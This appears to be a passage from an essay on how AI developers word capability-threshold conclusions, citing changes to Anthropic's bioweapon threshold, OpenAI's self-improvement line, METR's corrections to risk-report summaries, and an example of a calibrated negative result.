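Anthropic changed its thresholds while its clearest tests had stopped showing improvement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new definition. The old wording was vague, and there may have been good reasons to replace it, but someone comparing judgements from before and after the change could mistake the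 new definition for a finding about the models.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement requires progress to be five times as fast for several months, so about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the threshold was met. It proposes stopping when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That would be easier to check in principle, but measuring it would require many tasks that take skilled people months, and testers already struggle to find enough tasks that take days.

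Developers can keep precaution from becoming a habit by applying it to one capability at a time. OpenAI treated three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but judged that none reached High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Developers could also announce in advance what result would end the precaution, and run enough tests to make that result possible, which means at least nine tests in the 99-to-1 example.

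### Wording the conclusion

A report should use verbs that show whether a capability has been demonstrated or is being assumed as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, which leaves open whether they have that capability. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) made a definite claim, writing that GPT-6 Astra "meets" its Critical threshold in the same field, because with the right tools and access the model can find previously unknown security flaws.

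Readers should also be able to trace the reasoning behind the conclusion. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight public documents from four developers, treats documentation as stronger when an outsider can reconstruct how the measured capability, threshold, safeguards and remaining risk led to the decision.

METR's correction to Anthropic's summary of the Opus 4.6 survey is a good example to follow. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The longer wording shows how many people answered, that their answer covered any probability below 50%, and that some gave it only after the company contacted them.

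Estimates near a threshold need particular care. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

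Researchers should say when a conclusion rests on one person's judgement. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, based on their merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He began by warning that the assumptions and conclusion were his own, that some colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Before presenting their findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company could have vetoed or redacted the review but had redacted nothing.

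The archivist could write, "The model recovered none of five inked-over names, which we drew at random and tried once each from ordinary scans. We did not try raising the contrast. We put the chance that the model can recover such names at about 4%, or 10% if higher contrast would double its success rate. We will keep the scans offline until someone has tried a higher contrast." This is better than "The model can't read the inked-over names," which the archivist might be tempted to write.
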